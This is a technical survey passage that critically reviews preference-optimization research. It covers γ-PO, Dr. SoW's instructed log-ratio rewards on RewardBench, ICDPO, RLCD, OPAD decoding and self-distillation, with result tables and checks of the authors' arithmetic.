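The closest method to a missing control is γ-PO, from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which computes its target margins from the plain reward alone. It sets a larger target margin for pairs whose plain margin is already large and a smaller one for pairs whose plain margin is close to zero, on the grounds that narrow margins often indicate ambiguous or mislabelled pairs. A penalty keeps the target margins from becoming too unequal. The target margin follows an S-shaped curve as the plain margin grows.

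The argument for using a prompt has a gap. A developer can avoid the β-rescaling result without adding text to the query by subtracting a curved function of the plain margin, which does more than rescale β.

Sun and colleagues applied their offset to DPO with four models and compared it with β-DPO, which adjusts β during training. Each score below is the mean of three win rates judged by GPT-4: the length-corrected and uncorrected rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries.

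| Model | DPO | β-DPO | DPO with γ-PO's offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 | 42.9 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 41.6 | 45.7 |

The offset improved on DPO every time, and training took only 0.7% longer. The largest gain comes mostly from Qwen's Arena-Hard score, which rose from 54.3% to 68.4%. A method that allows for a fixed share of flipped labels reached 65.2% on the same benchmark, so DPO may have been an unusually weak baseline for that model. With Llama, adjusting β worked better than adjusting individual margins. Gains of a similar kind are therefore possible without a prompt, though the prompt may still have contributed in self-refined DPO, which used different models and data.

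Other methods take their offsets from new labels or from the model's probabilities. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. Its loss subtracts the weaker pair's margin from the stronger pair's, with the weaker pair's margin held constant. Unlike a prompt, these labels give direct evidence of a preference's size, and they can compare pairs from different queries. *AMaPO* (2025) also gives each pair an adaptive margin. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss when the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one. The penalty applies to the response that the reference model produces by always choosing the most likely next token.

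A few months before self-refined DPO, Liu and colleagues subtracted a prompt-based score inside the DPO loss. This offset is the context-derived reward under two opposed instructions, capped at both ends, and it keeps what the model knew before preference training. When they compared the method with and without the offset on safety questions, GPT-4 preferred the answers with it 30% of the time and those without it 17%, with ties in the remaining 53%.

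This is better evidence that a prompt-based offset can help, because the comparison removes only the offset and keeps the rest of the method. However, the offset may have helped by compensating for wrong labels. Liu and colleagues used no human labels in the training data. They generated each pair by answering a query under the two opposed instructions, and treated the answer to the favourable instruction as the preferred one. This is sometimes wrong, and a negative offset weakens or even reverses the training pressure towards a positive margin. Human-labelled pairs contain mistakes too, but the same offset may help little with them, because the score agreed with labels only slightly more often than chance on responses from an existing data set.

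Two more recent papers share the motivation of self-refined DPO. *InSPO* (2025) argues that DPO doesn't use a model's capacity for self-reflection, because it doesn't exploit the comparison between the two responses in a pair. *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, by Ma, Tian and colleagues, observes that a fixed instruction can lead a model to write responses that people prefer, without specific feedback or a first draft to improve. This observation is about writing responses, whereas self-refined DPO depends on how accurately the model scores existing ones.

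## Scoring responses with instructions added after training

Self-refined DPO keeps changing the model that computes its scores, which makes the prompt's contribution hard to isolate. When the instruction is added only after training, with both models' weights frozen and the test pairs unchanged, any change in ranking accuracy must come from the added text. In *CDR*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured this change for several kinds of instruction. They revised the paper in January 2025 and renamed the method Dr. SoW, short for "density ratio of strong over weak".

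### Guidelines and examples for two frozen models

Dr. SoW gives a response the score

log π_strong(y | x, p) − log π_weak(y | x, p)

The two models come from the same family, and the strong one writes responses that people prefer. In the main experiment, the strong model is Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO and the weak one is OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, which has had supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses) but no DPO. Without an instruction, this pair's accuracy in each section of RewardBench is within 0.1 points of what Lambert and colleagues reported for the DPO model's implicit reward. The experiment therefore tests the instructed reward, with β left out.

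The team wrote a set of instructions for each of three sections of RewardBench. The safety set has four guidelines: answer constructive questions, recognise jokes and fiction, refuse harmful requests, and treat sensitive topics with empathy. The code and mathematics set stresses logic, accuracy and precision. The chat-hard set calls for attention to detail and a careful reading of what the user wants.

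Each set also includes a worked example with a question, a good response, a bad response and an explanation of the difference. The real query and the label "Good Assistant" come next, and the two models compute their probabilities for the response after that label. Whatever the subject, they score the response as if a good assistant had written it. The template also includes a request for a "relevant, correct, and logical answer".

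Some of the examples unexpectedly favour explanation and tidy writing over correctness. In the mathematics example, the bad response to 3(x − 2) = 9 gives the right answer, x = 5, but no working. In one of the reasoning examples, the bad account of cell division is accurate but badly punctuated. In a chat-hard example about photosynthesis, the bad response is correct but, at one line, too short.

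Xu and colleagues used a router to choose a set of instructions for each query. The router is a separate language model (Mixtral 8x7B Instruct) that classifies the query as safety, code and mathematics, or chat. Chat queries get no instruction because the plain log-ratio did best on RewardBench's Chat section, which they consider the most important for later training.

### Accuracy with each set of instructions

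The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent. The two rows marked "perfect router" use the correct section for every pair instead of the router's prediction.

| Instructions | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Safety set | 88.3 | 61.8 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 82.5 |
| Code and mathematics set | 91.6 | 60.1 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 83.0 |
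| Chat-hard set | 89.1 | 69.7 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| Router | 93.9 | 56.8 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 |
| Perfect router, no instruction for chat | 92.2 | 60.5 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 83.4 |
| Perfect router, chat-hard set for chat | 89.1 | 69.7 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 84.9 |

The overall score should be the average of the four section scores, but the published figures for the safety set, the code and mathematics set and the router are 0.2 or 0.3 points higher. This doesn't affect their order. Xu and colleagues write that the safety set gains 7.6 points on Safety, but the figures in their table give a gain of 8.6.

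All three sets raised the overall score by more than 5 points without changing any weights, which refutes the strong form of the argument that training has already fixed the reward. The increase also put the log-ratio above RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model that scored 80.4 and that Xu and colleagues describe as the best trained from the same Mistral model. Another explicit 7B model, Eurus-RM-7b, averages 82.8 over the same four sections in the results of Lambert and colleagues, so the instructed reward was competitive for its size but not clearly ahead. The gap to ArmoRM, the best explicit 8B model of the time, was larger, as ArmoRM scored 90.4.

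The gains don't follow the subject of the instructions very closely. On Reasoning, the code and mathematics set added 15.9 points, but the safety set added 13.9 and the chat-hard set 12.1. On Safety, the safety set added 8.6 points and the code and mathematics set 7.5. The matching set had a large advantage only on Chat Hard, where the chat-hard set added 9.2 points, the safety set added 1.3 and the code and mathematics set lowered the score by 0.4.

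With a perfect router and the chat-hard set for both kinds of chat, accuracy was 84.9%, which is 7.7 points higher than with no instruction. Using the chat-hard set for every query gained 6.3 points, so matching the instructions to the subject added at most 1.4 more. The real router did worse than the single set, partly because a Chat Hard query can look like any other chat query. The difficulty lies in the rejected response, which the router does not take as input.

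Accuracy on easy chat pairs fell under all three sets, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. The largest fall amounts to only 14 of the section's 358 pairs, but most ordinary chatbot requests are more like these pairs than like trick questions.

Changing the worked example gives the same impression. The team tried 17 examples one at a time, and the overall score stayed between 81.7 and 83.9. One chat-hard example produced 91.9 on Safety, higher than any of the three safety examples did. Another scored 89.7 on Reasoning, matching the best reasoning example. On Chat Hard, scores with the six chat-hard examples ranged from 59.9 to 69.3, so even the one gain that looked specific to its subject depended on which example the team picked. Xu and colleagues suggest that noise and overfitting to a small test set could explain the differences between examples.

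### One sentence in front of every query

The prompts behind the main results combine guidelines with examples. A further experiment with the safety set tests the two separately, starting from a prompt that contains no criterion: "You are a helpful AI assistant."

| Text given to both models | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
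| The one sentence | 91.1 | 60.8 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 80.1 |
| With guideline 1 | 93.8 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| With guidelines 1–2 | 94.7 | 57.7 | 89.3 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| With guidelines 1–3 | 93.0 | 60.1 | 90.2 | 82.4 | 81.7 |
| With guidelines 1–4 | 91.1 | 59.2 | 91.6 | 77.6 | 79.9 |
| With guidelines 1–5 | 89.4 | 55.9 | 87.8 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| Guidelines 1–4 and an example | 88.3 | 61.8 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 82.5 |

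The single sentence stating that the writer is a helpful assistant raised Reasoning by 14 points, nearly as much as the full code and mathematics set did. That sentence contains no information about which proof is valid or which program has a bug, so most of the improvement on Reasoning can't be due to a written standard of good reasoning. The published overall score for the sentence, 80.1, may be too low, since its four section scores average 80.8.

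A result from RewardBench suggests where the 14.0-point gain from the instruction might come from. When Lambert and colleagues removed the reference model and ranked responses by this DPO model's own probabilities, accuracy rose by 13.7 points on Reasoning but fell by 48.7 on Safety. Subtracting the uninstructed reference model's log-probabilities therefore lowers accuracy on these reasoning pairs. An instruction changes the ranking only through the difference between its effects on the two models' log-probabilities, and it could help by making the subtraction less harmful. The similar sizes of the two gains fit this explanation but could be a coincidence. The log-probabilities of both models, with and without the instruction, would settle the question.

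The Reasoning section could also exaggerate the effect. Its mathematics pairs set reference answers against incorrect answers from language models, and Lambert and colleagues warn that the formats in this section may contain spurious cues. A short prompt could make one format more probable than the other without making the reward any better at judging mathematics. This is less likely with the code pairs, because the two programs often differ by only a token or two. Separate scores for code and mathematics would therefore be informative, since each counts for half of the section.

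On safety, the one sentence added only 1.1 points and the four guidelines added another 8.1, so the content of the text does seem to matter here. The second guideline, on responding playfully to jokes, games and fictional scenarios, added the most, at 5.4 points. The third, on refusing harmful requests, added 0.9. This makes some sense for RewardBench, where a third of the safety pairs have a harmless query with an alarming word in it. But the team added the guidelines in one fixed order, and each might have added a different amount in another order.

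The guidelines raised Safety from 83.5 to 91.6 but lowered Reasoning from 87.8 to 77.6. Adding a fifth guideline, to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, lowered the score in every section. Adding a worked example to the first four brought Reasoning back to 87.7 and left Safety almost unchanged. The recovery in Reasoning may have little to do with safety, since the template around the example includes an instruction to give a correct and logical answer.

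So the safety set has at least two effects. Its guidelines make the reward more accurate on safety, while its example and general phrasing help with reasoning, which the guidelines don't mention. Safety guidelines aren't necessary for a high Safety score, since the code and mathematics set reached 89.9 without any. Running the same experiment on that set would show whether its general phrasing or its example was responsible.

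### Guidelines chosen by a search

People wrote the guidelines above and compared different versions on RewardBench. For example, they dropped the fifth guideline because it lowered the score. The final scores are therefore probably a little too high. A fairer test would use pairs that did not influence the instructions, such as those in the newer benchmark by Malik and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues also tried an automatic search that avoids most of this problem. It starts from a short prompt and repeats three steps:

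1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct proposes several new guidelines.
2. The program adds each one to the current prompt and measures how accurately the instructed log-ratio ranks a set of labelled pairs.
3. It keeps the best guideline if the accuracy has improved, and otherwise stops.

The search used labelled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate data set of preferences about safety, and produced two wordy guidelines about avoiding hate, redirecting harmful questions and encouraging respectful dialogue. On the Safety section of RewardBench, accuracy was 87.6% with these guidelines and 83.5% with the one-sentence prompt, a difference of about 30 pairs out of 740.

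This is the cleanest evidence in the study that written text can improve a trained reward on the criterion it describes, because the words were chosen using one data set and tested on another, and the one-sentence prompt controls for the mere presence of extra text. However, the improvement was narrow. Compared with the one-sentence prompt, Chat Hard fell by 7.1 points and Reasoning by 7.8, so the overall score dropped from 80.1 to 78.3. Adding a worked example raised the overall score to 81.8, close to the handwritten set's 82.5.

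The search also needs labels. Xu and colleagues present Dr. SoW as a way to do without human preference data, but here the developer uses labelled pairs to choose which guidelines to keep. The weights stay the same, but in effect the developer is fitting a prompt to preferences. This may need far fewer labels than fitting weights, because the search only chooses among a few candidate sentences.

### Asking the same model to judge

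A simpler way to use written guidelines is to show the model the guidelines and both responses and ask which response is better. When the team tried this with the DPO model and the same instructions, it scored 53.0 on Chat, 49.5 on Chat Hard, 48.3 on Safety and 52.1 on Reasoning. Its published overall score was 50.0, no better than chance. The log-ratio between the same model and its weaker partner scored 77.2 without instructions and over 82 with them.

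The contrast shows that a model's probabilities can contain information about quality that the model can't express as a verdict. Some small models can judge responses. Prometheus 7B, which was fine-tuned for evaluation, scored 72.4 as a judge in the tests by Lambert and colleagues, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 85.2 in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. The DPO model was trained to answer questions, not to compare answers. A score of exactly 50 could also come from a trivial failure, such as always choosing the first response.

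The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the log-ratio uses two models and the judge uses only one. The team developed its instructions by watching the accuracy of the log-ratio. A prompt developed for judging might have done better, though it would have needed a large improvement to match the log-ratio.

### Choosing a weaker denominator

The "strong over weak" in the name refers to a separate claim that a log-ratio becomes a better reward as the quality gap between its two models grows. If so, the reference model that DPO used in training may not be the best one for scoring. Xu and colleagues call DPO's own ratio an "empirically suboptimal special case".

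In their first test, Xu and colleagues used models from Chen and colleagues, who ran DPO for several rounds with the previous policy as the reference model each time. For both the Mistral and the Llama family, the test included the base model (trained only on general text), the supervised model, and the policies after the first, second and third rounds. In theory, the right denominator for each policy is the model from the round before, but the base model gave higher RewardBench scores.

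The log-ratio over the base model is a sum of steps. Call the three policies π₁, π₂ and π₃, and the supervised model π_SFT. Then

log(π₃ / π_base) = log(π₃ / π₂) + log(π₂ / π₁) + log(π₁ / π_SFT) + log(π_SFT / π_base)

The theoretical choice of denominator keeps only the first term. Using the base model as the denominator adds the implicit rewards of the two earlier rounds and everything that supervised fine-tuning changed.

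The sum's better result is not very surprising, given where the labels came from. Xu and colleagues write that an external reward function labelled the new pairs in each round. According to Chen and colleagues, the labels came from the model's own implicit reward, corrected for length. The third round's reward is thus fitted largely to the second round's scores, and even a perfect fit would reproduce the mistakes in those scores. The first round is a fairer test because it used the original preference pairs, and the base model was the better denominator there too. This is evidence that a trained implicit reward does not reach the optimum, since at the optimum the extra term could only have hurt.

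The pair of models in the main experiment behaved in the opposite way. Xu and colleagues scored the pair with three ratios, all without instructions.

| Log-ratio | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model over supervised model | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Supervised model over base model | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO model over base model | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |

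For each response, the score in the last row is the sum of the scores in the first two. On Safety, supervised fine-tuning contributed little more than noise, and adding it to a good reward lowered performance by almost 20 points. On Chat Hard, it contributed something useful, and adding it raised performance by 5 points. A weaker denominator therefore helps when earlier training stages taught the model something about the quality being tested, and otherwise hurts.

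This also explains why a "wrong" reference model brought accuracy down to chance in the tests by Lambert and colleagues. When the reference model comes from a different line of training than the policy, the log-ratio includes many differences unrelated to improvement. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend using two models from the same family and, if the denominator is a supervised model, using a strong model trained from it as the numerator. For a model trained with one round of DPO, this means using DPO's reference model as the denominator.

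The second test covered 221 pairings of 10 Llama and 11 Mistral models. Xu and colleagues report a strong correlation between the gap in two models' Arena-Hard scores and the pair's accuracy on RewardBench. When the gap was near zero, accuracy was about 50%.

The number of pairings overstates the number of distinct comparisons. It equals 10² + 11², the number produced by dividing every model in a family by every model in that family, including itself. A model divided by itself gives every response a score of zero. Swapping the two models reverses every ranking, so a ratio that scores 70% becomes one that scores 30%. That leaves 100 distinct pairs, each counted twice. Part of the correlation therefore reflects that putting the better model in the numerator beats chance. Only half of the plot is needed to test whether a large gap between the models is better than a moderate one.

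Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct is an exception. It had the highest Arena-Hard score in its family but didn't work correspondingly well as the numerator. Xu and colleagues attribute its score to intensive supervised training rather than to closer alignment with human preferences. If so, the Arena-Hard gap doesn't always measure the difference in alignment that the hypothesis depends on.

Five of the methods used to train the strong model in these pairings (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO, ORPO and SimPO) have no reference model in their training objective, so they don't fit a log-ratio to preferences. Nearly all the preference-trained models still gave an effective reward with a base or supervised model as the denominator. The algebra behind DPO helps explain this. Any policy, however it was trained, is optimal for the reward β log(π / π_ref), so the log-ratio always describes the reward that would account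 for the change from the weak model to the strong one, and the quality of that reward depends on whether the change was an improvement.

### Training on the instructed labels

A reward that ranks test pairs well should also produce good training labels. To check this, the team sampled 32 responses to each UltraFeedback query from Llama 3 8B Instruct. They labelled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a random other response as rejected, with a limit on the difference in length. They trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares average log-probabilities per token, and tuned the training settings separately for each set of labels.

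| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected (%) | Response length | Arena-Hard (%) | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9 | 22.6 | 1,899 | 22.3 | 596 |
| Log-ratio, no instructions | 39.9 | 40.1 | 2,008 | 34.6 | 571 |
| Log-ratio, safety set | 30.0 | 44.7 | 2,850 | 39.4 | 777 |
| Log-ratio, code and mathematics set | 36.0 | 33.1 | 1,853 | 30.4 | 545 |
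| Log-ratio, router | 40.7 | 46.1 | 2,229 | 37.4 | 643 |
| ArmoRM (explicit) | 55.2 | 48.2 | 1,651 | 30.6 | 475 |

The main result is a rise from 22.9% to 40.7% on AlpacaEval 2, but the plain log-ratio accounts for 17.0 of those 17.8 points. Instructions chosen by the router added the other 0.8 points, and they added 2.8 points on Arena-Hard, or 14 more wins in 500. Either difference could easily be due to chance. The router gives chat queries no instruction, so the labels made with and without the router should be nearly the same for those queries, which helps to explain why the results are so close.

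Using one set of instructions for every query made the length-corrected result worse. With the safety set, it fell from 39.9% to 30.0%, even though the same instructions had raised RewardBench accuracy by 5 points. The responses became 42% longer, and the GPT-4 judge favoured them before the correction for length. Most preferred responses in RewardBench are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, so the benchmark does little to reveal the kind of length bias that Chen and colleagues had to correct.

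Arena-Hard's win rate, on which the safety set appears to be the best source of labels, is not corrected for length. Among the five trained models in the table, it rises almost exactly with response length, from about 30% for the two models with the shortest responses to 39.4% for the one with the longest. The model trained on ArmoRM's labels wrote the shortest responses and came near the bottom on Arena-Hard, but it was easily first on the length-corrected AlpacaEval score. The router's 2.8 points also came with responses that were 13% longer.

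Labels from the one-sentence prompt would be a good control, as would labels from the chat-hard set, which had the highest accuracy of the three on RewardBench. Without these controls, it is hard to tell whether the guidelines themselves improved the training data.

Instructions helped more when the log-ratio was weaker. With a log-ratio of the supervised model over the base model, neither of which had preference training, the plain labels barely improved on the starting model, with 23.3% on the length-corrected AlpacaEval and 23.5% on Arena-Hard. The router's instructions raised these scores to 27.5% and 30.4%. A base model has little practice following instructions, so subtracting its instruction shift probably removes less of the supervised model's response to the guidelines. If so, instructions help most when the model in the denominator is least able to use them, and the gain comes from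 supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training.

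## Rewards made from the instruction alone

Some methods leave out preference training altogether. They keep DPO's formula, in which the reward is the log-ratio between an improved model and its starting point, but the "improved" model is just the starting model with extra text in its input:

log π(y | x, p) − log π(y | x)

This reward comes from text added to the context, and it replaces the reward learned from preference data. The added text is either example conversations or a written principle, depending on the method.

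An instruction may not improve a DPO reward even if a context-derived reward works well, because the instructed DPO reward subtracts what the reference model could already do with the instruction.

### Demonstrations in place of training

In ICDPO, Song and colleagues place two demonstration conversations with good responses before the query. They treat the model given this input as the optimal policy in DPO's reward formula.

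To justify this, they cite earlier work on attention, the operation through which a language model uses the preceding text. If one drops the normalising step in attention, its output for a new token is a matrix multiplied by a vector q, and the demonstrations simply add a second matrix:

(W + ΔW) q

Demonstrations therefore act somewhat like a temporary change to the weights. This makes the analogy with training reasonable, but it doesn't show that the change moves the model towards what people prefer.

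ICDPO samples three responses from the model with demonstrations and returns the one with the highest score. A second version compares good demonstrations, d₊, with bad ones, d₋:

log π(y | d₊, x) − log π(y | d₋, x)

The templates for this version also contain opposed written instructions, one to give a response that is as polite, harmless, helpful and honest as possible, and the other to give one that is offensive, harmful, helpless and misleading. The experiments don't separate the effect of these instructions from that of the demonstrations.

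As written in the paper, the score also departs from DPO's formula by adding a response's token probabilities instead of multiplying them. Suppose a response has three tokens, and the demonstrations raise the probability of the last from 0.001 to 0.1 while the others stay at 0.9. The true log-ratio is 4.6, but the log of the ratio of sums is only 0.05. A single very unlikely word, which may be the one that makes a response harmful, would hardly affect the score.

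### What scoring adds to the demonstrations

The table shows results for Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF, with demonstrations written by Llama 2 7B Chat. A separate reward model scored the final responses, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 9.59 | −33.22 | −11.82 |
| Demonstrations, random choice of three responses | 94.79 | 32.68 | 63.73 |
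| Demonstrations and scoring | 99.29 | 38.34 | 68.81 |
| Scoring with opposed demonstrations | 97.26 | 45.08 | 71.16 |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 2 Chat's responses | 77.59 | 49.29 | 63.43 |

About nine-tenths of the total improvement comes from writing the responses with demonstrations in the input. Choosing among those responses with the score adds 5.1 points, and opposed demonstrations add another 2.4. The gain from scoring is small but consistent, ranging from 5.1 to 10.0 points across three base models and two sources of demonstrations.

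The quality of the demonstrations matters a lot. When they came from the original HH-RLHF responses, Mistral with both demonstrations and scoring reached −12.40, slightly below its result with neither.

Song and colleagues also tested how well the score ranks responses, which is closer to what a reward has to do. GPT-4 ranked three candidate responses to each of 200 queries. The log-ratio matched GPT-4's order much better than the model's probability with demonstrations did, so subtracting the plain log-probability is important. Scores from Llama 2 Chat generally matched GPT-4's order even better.

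When Song and colleagues used their score to choose among a DPO-trained Mistral's responses, the total rose from 69.26 to 71.84. In this test, the DPO-trained model took the place of the model given demonstrations, so the score was the ordinary implicit reward averaged over tokens, and the gain is not evidence that added text improves a DPO reward.

### Labelling pairs with contrasting prompts

Added text can also produce preference labels. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) generates one response with a prompt that encourages a quality and another with a prompt that discourages it, then labels the first as preferred based only on which prompt produced it. The method trains an explicit reward model on these pairs and then uses reinforcement learning, so it doesn't involve an implicit reward.

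The usual alternative, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), generates both responses with the same prompt and asks a model which is better. The responses are often so similar that the model's choice is mostly noise. In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone, and both RLAIF responses help, while the contrasting prompts produce a refusal and an enthusiastic endorsement.

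Yang and colleagues recommend wording the two prompts as similarly as possible, for instance by changing only "harmless" to "harmful" in the brackets before the response. Otherwise the responses may differ in ways unrelated to harm, and the reward model will learn those differences too. They think this similarity often matters more than making the prompts strongly opposed.

Human raters compared the resulting models with models trained by RLAIF. In each comparison the two scores add up to 9.

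| Task | 7B model makes the pairs: RLCD / RLAIF | 30B model makes the pairs: RLCD / RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 / 3.38 | 4.71 / 4.29 |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 / 3.12 | 4.51 / 4.49 |
| Story outlines | 5.97 / 3.03 | 4.76 / 4.24 |

Contrasting prompts have a large advantage with the small model and almost none with the larger one. They seem to help mainly when a model is too weak to judge responses directly, which was common in 2023 but is less so now.

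Liu and colleagues derive an offset for the DPO loss from two opposed instructions, and also use contrasting prompts to generate their response pairs. Their ablations suggest that the contrast matters more when generating the responses than when scoring them. GPT-4 preferred the full method by 53% to 24% over a version that generated both responses from the same prompt. The gap was smaller when only the offset was removed.

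The trained model also beat the original model given the favourable instruction, by 47% to 18%, so training did more than reproduce the instruction's effect. It beat models trained on human labels by 45% to 34% for DPO and 40% to 38% for RLHF. The RLHF result is close to a tie, although Liu and colleagues describe their method as surpassing RLHF.

### Steering each token with a principle

In *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the added text is a written principle, and the score affects the response as the model writes it. At each position, the method (OPAD) computes the next-token probabilities with and without the principle. It then applies the formula for an optimal policy, with the prompted model as the reference model and the log-ratio of the two probabilities as the reward. The result is

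p(y_t) ∝ π(y_t | x, p, y_<t)^(1 + 1/β) / π(y_t | x, y_<t)^(1/β)

The method exaggerates whatever the principle changes. Suppose there are two possible next words, and the principle raises the probability of the first from 0.2 to 0.4. With β = 1, the unnormalised values are 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8 and 0.6²/0.8 = 0.45, so the first word's probability becomes 0.64. A model that always picks the most likely word would now pick the first, which it would not do with prompting alone.

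The published reward also includes the previous token's log-ratio. That token is already fixed, so its log-ratio is the same for every candidate for the next token and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Zhu and colleagues still report that including it raised the win rate against ordinary prompting from 30.3% to 35.8% with Vicuna 7B. Either the code differs from the formula, or the comparison is noisy by several points.

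The theoretical argument for OPAD is that moving the prompted model away from the unprompted one can substitute for moving it towards people's preferences. This requires that the unprompted model matches those preferences poorly, that the principle matches them well, and that the unprompted model can produce everything the prompted one can. The argument depends almost entirely on the second condition, because a model can differ from a poor one in many ways, most of them bad, and only the principle distinguishes the good ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition may not hold for general helpfulness and safety, because instruction-tuned models already reflect these preferences.

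The fairest control is a model that receives the same principle without the exaggeration. Llama 3 70B judged 400 responses for each comparison below. In the role tests, the principle is to write as a researcher, a manager, a poet or a talk show host.

| Model | HH-RLHF: OPAD wins / loses (%) | Roles: OPAD wins / loses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 32.5 / 24.8 | 30.3 / 22.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.5 / 27.5 | 56.0 / 7.5 |
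| Vicuna 13B | 46.8 / 25.3 | 46.5 / 15.3 |
| Vicuna 33B | 35.5 / 27.3 | 39.5 / 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 19.5 / 16.5 | 35.0 / 15.0 |

OPAD helps most with roles and with mid-sized models. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has already had preference training, the difference on HH-RLHF could be due to chance.

The judge's instructions limit what these results show about preferences. In the role tests, the judge has to pick the response that better fits the role. On HH-RLHF, its instructions repeat nearly every criterion in the principle, including the request for background information. The results are good evidence that OPAD makes a model follow the principle or role it is given more closely, but whether people would prefer the responses depends on the content of that principle or role.

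Following the text too closely makes responses worse. In the role tests, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 reduced wins from 55.5% to 39.0% and raised losses from 7.3% to 48.8%. Zhu and colleagues also warn of formulaic or rigid responses. The method takes about twice as long per token because it needs both sets of probabilities.

On HH-RLHF with Vicuna 7B, using a principle through OPAD worked about as well as DPO training. OPAD won 37.0% of comparisons with the DPO-trained model and lost 36.8%, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. It won 25.3% and lost 36.3% against a method that sampled 16 responses and kept the one that a trained reward model scored highest.

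### Self-distillation as reward maximisation

A developer can also train a model on a context-derived reward so that it keeps the improvement once the text is removed. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the query and a demonstration, c, of how to answer it. The student receives only the query and writes a response. Training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

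The derivation starts from the same regularised objective as RLHF, except that the penalty keeps each new policy close to the current one, π_k. By the same algebra as in DPO, the reward is β times the log-ratio of the best next policy, π*, to π_k, plus a constant.

Nobody knows π*. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore introduce the in-context assumption, which is that the model with a demonstration approximates the best next policy. Substituting π(y | x, c) for π*, and dropping β and the constant, gives

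r(x, y, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log π_k(y | x)

They show that a gradient step that increases this reward is, on average, the same as one that reduces the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. So a method that looks like imitation is also reinforcement learning with a context-derived reward.

With a fixed teacher, this reward shrinks as the student learns, reaching zero for every response once the student matches the teacher. DPO's implicit reward instead starts at zero and grows during training. A developer who wants to keep using the reward to score responses has to save the original model.

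Shenfeld and colleagues found that the opposite KL divergence, from teacher to student, worked best, so their main results come from a variant that the derivation doesn't strictly cover.

### Testing the in-context assumption

The assumption is that the teacher earns nearly the highest possible reward while staying as close as possible to the current policy.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested both parts with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the task of choosing the correct call to a software tool. The model succeeded on 42% of the examples without a demonstration and on all of them with one. They read 50 of its reasoning traces and found them all valid. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms), compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

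The first result is limited because each demonstration answers the same query the model then has to answer. It shows only that the model can make sensible use of a correct answer. A principle such as "be honest and harmless" gives no answer to copy, so the result is little evidence of how well the assumption would hold for written instructions.

The second comparison shows that the teacher is closer to the original model than the fine-tuned model is, but not that it is as close as possible. The closest policy that always succeeds is the original model restricted to its successful responses. If the original succeeds 42% of the time, the average divergence of that policy is at least −log 0.42, or 0.87 nats. The teacher's divergence of 0.68 is below this minimum, so the divergence and the success rate can't be directly comparable. The divergence might be an average per token, for example, or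 the success rate might come from the model's single most likely answer.

Self-distillation worked well as a training method. In a test of new facts about natural disasters in 2025, it reached 89% accuracy, against 80% for fine-tuning on question-answer pairs. On questions that needed the facts only indirectly, it reached 98%, against 80% for fine-tuning. The method depends on the model's ability to use a demonstration. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion.

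The student also picked up habits that make sense only for the teacher, such as sometimes beginning with "Based on the text…" when it had no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens during training, which they call a heuristic fix. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) lists related problems from other recent work, including bias from the added text and shifts that are weak or merely stylistic.

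### Which text helps the teacher

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a teacher with more information teaches better. It used competition mathematics and gave the teacher one of five texts: the full solution, the name of a strategy, a general framing of the problem, the problem's category, or the final answer alone. The scores are percentages averaged over three competitions.

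| Text given to the teacher | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.93 | 60.28 | 62.13 |
| Full solution | 43.89 | 63.43 | 66.67 |
| Strategy | 40.83 | 64.07 | 68.24 |
| Framing | 42.78 | 64.81 | 66.85 |
| Category | 43.61 | 64.63 | 67.22 |
| Answer only | 42.13 | 63.61 | 66.76 |

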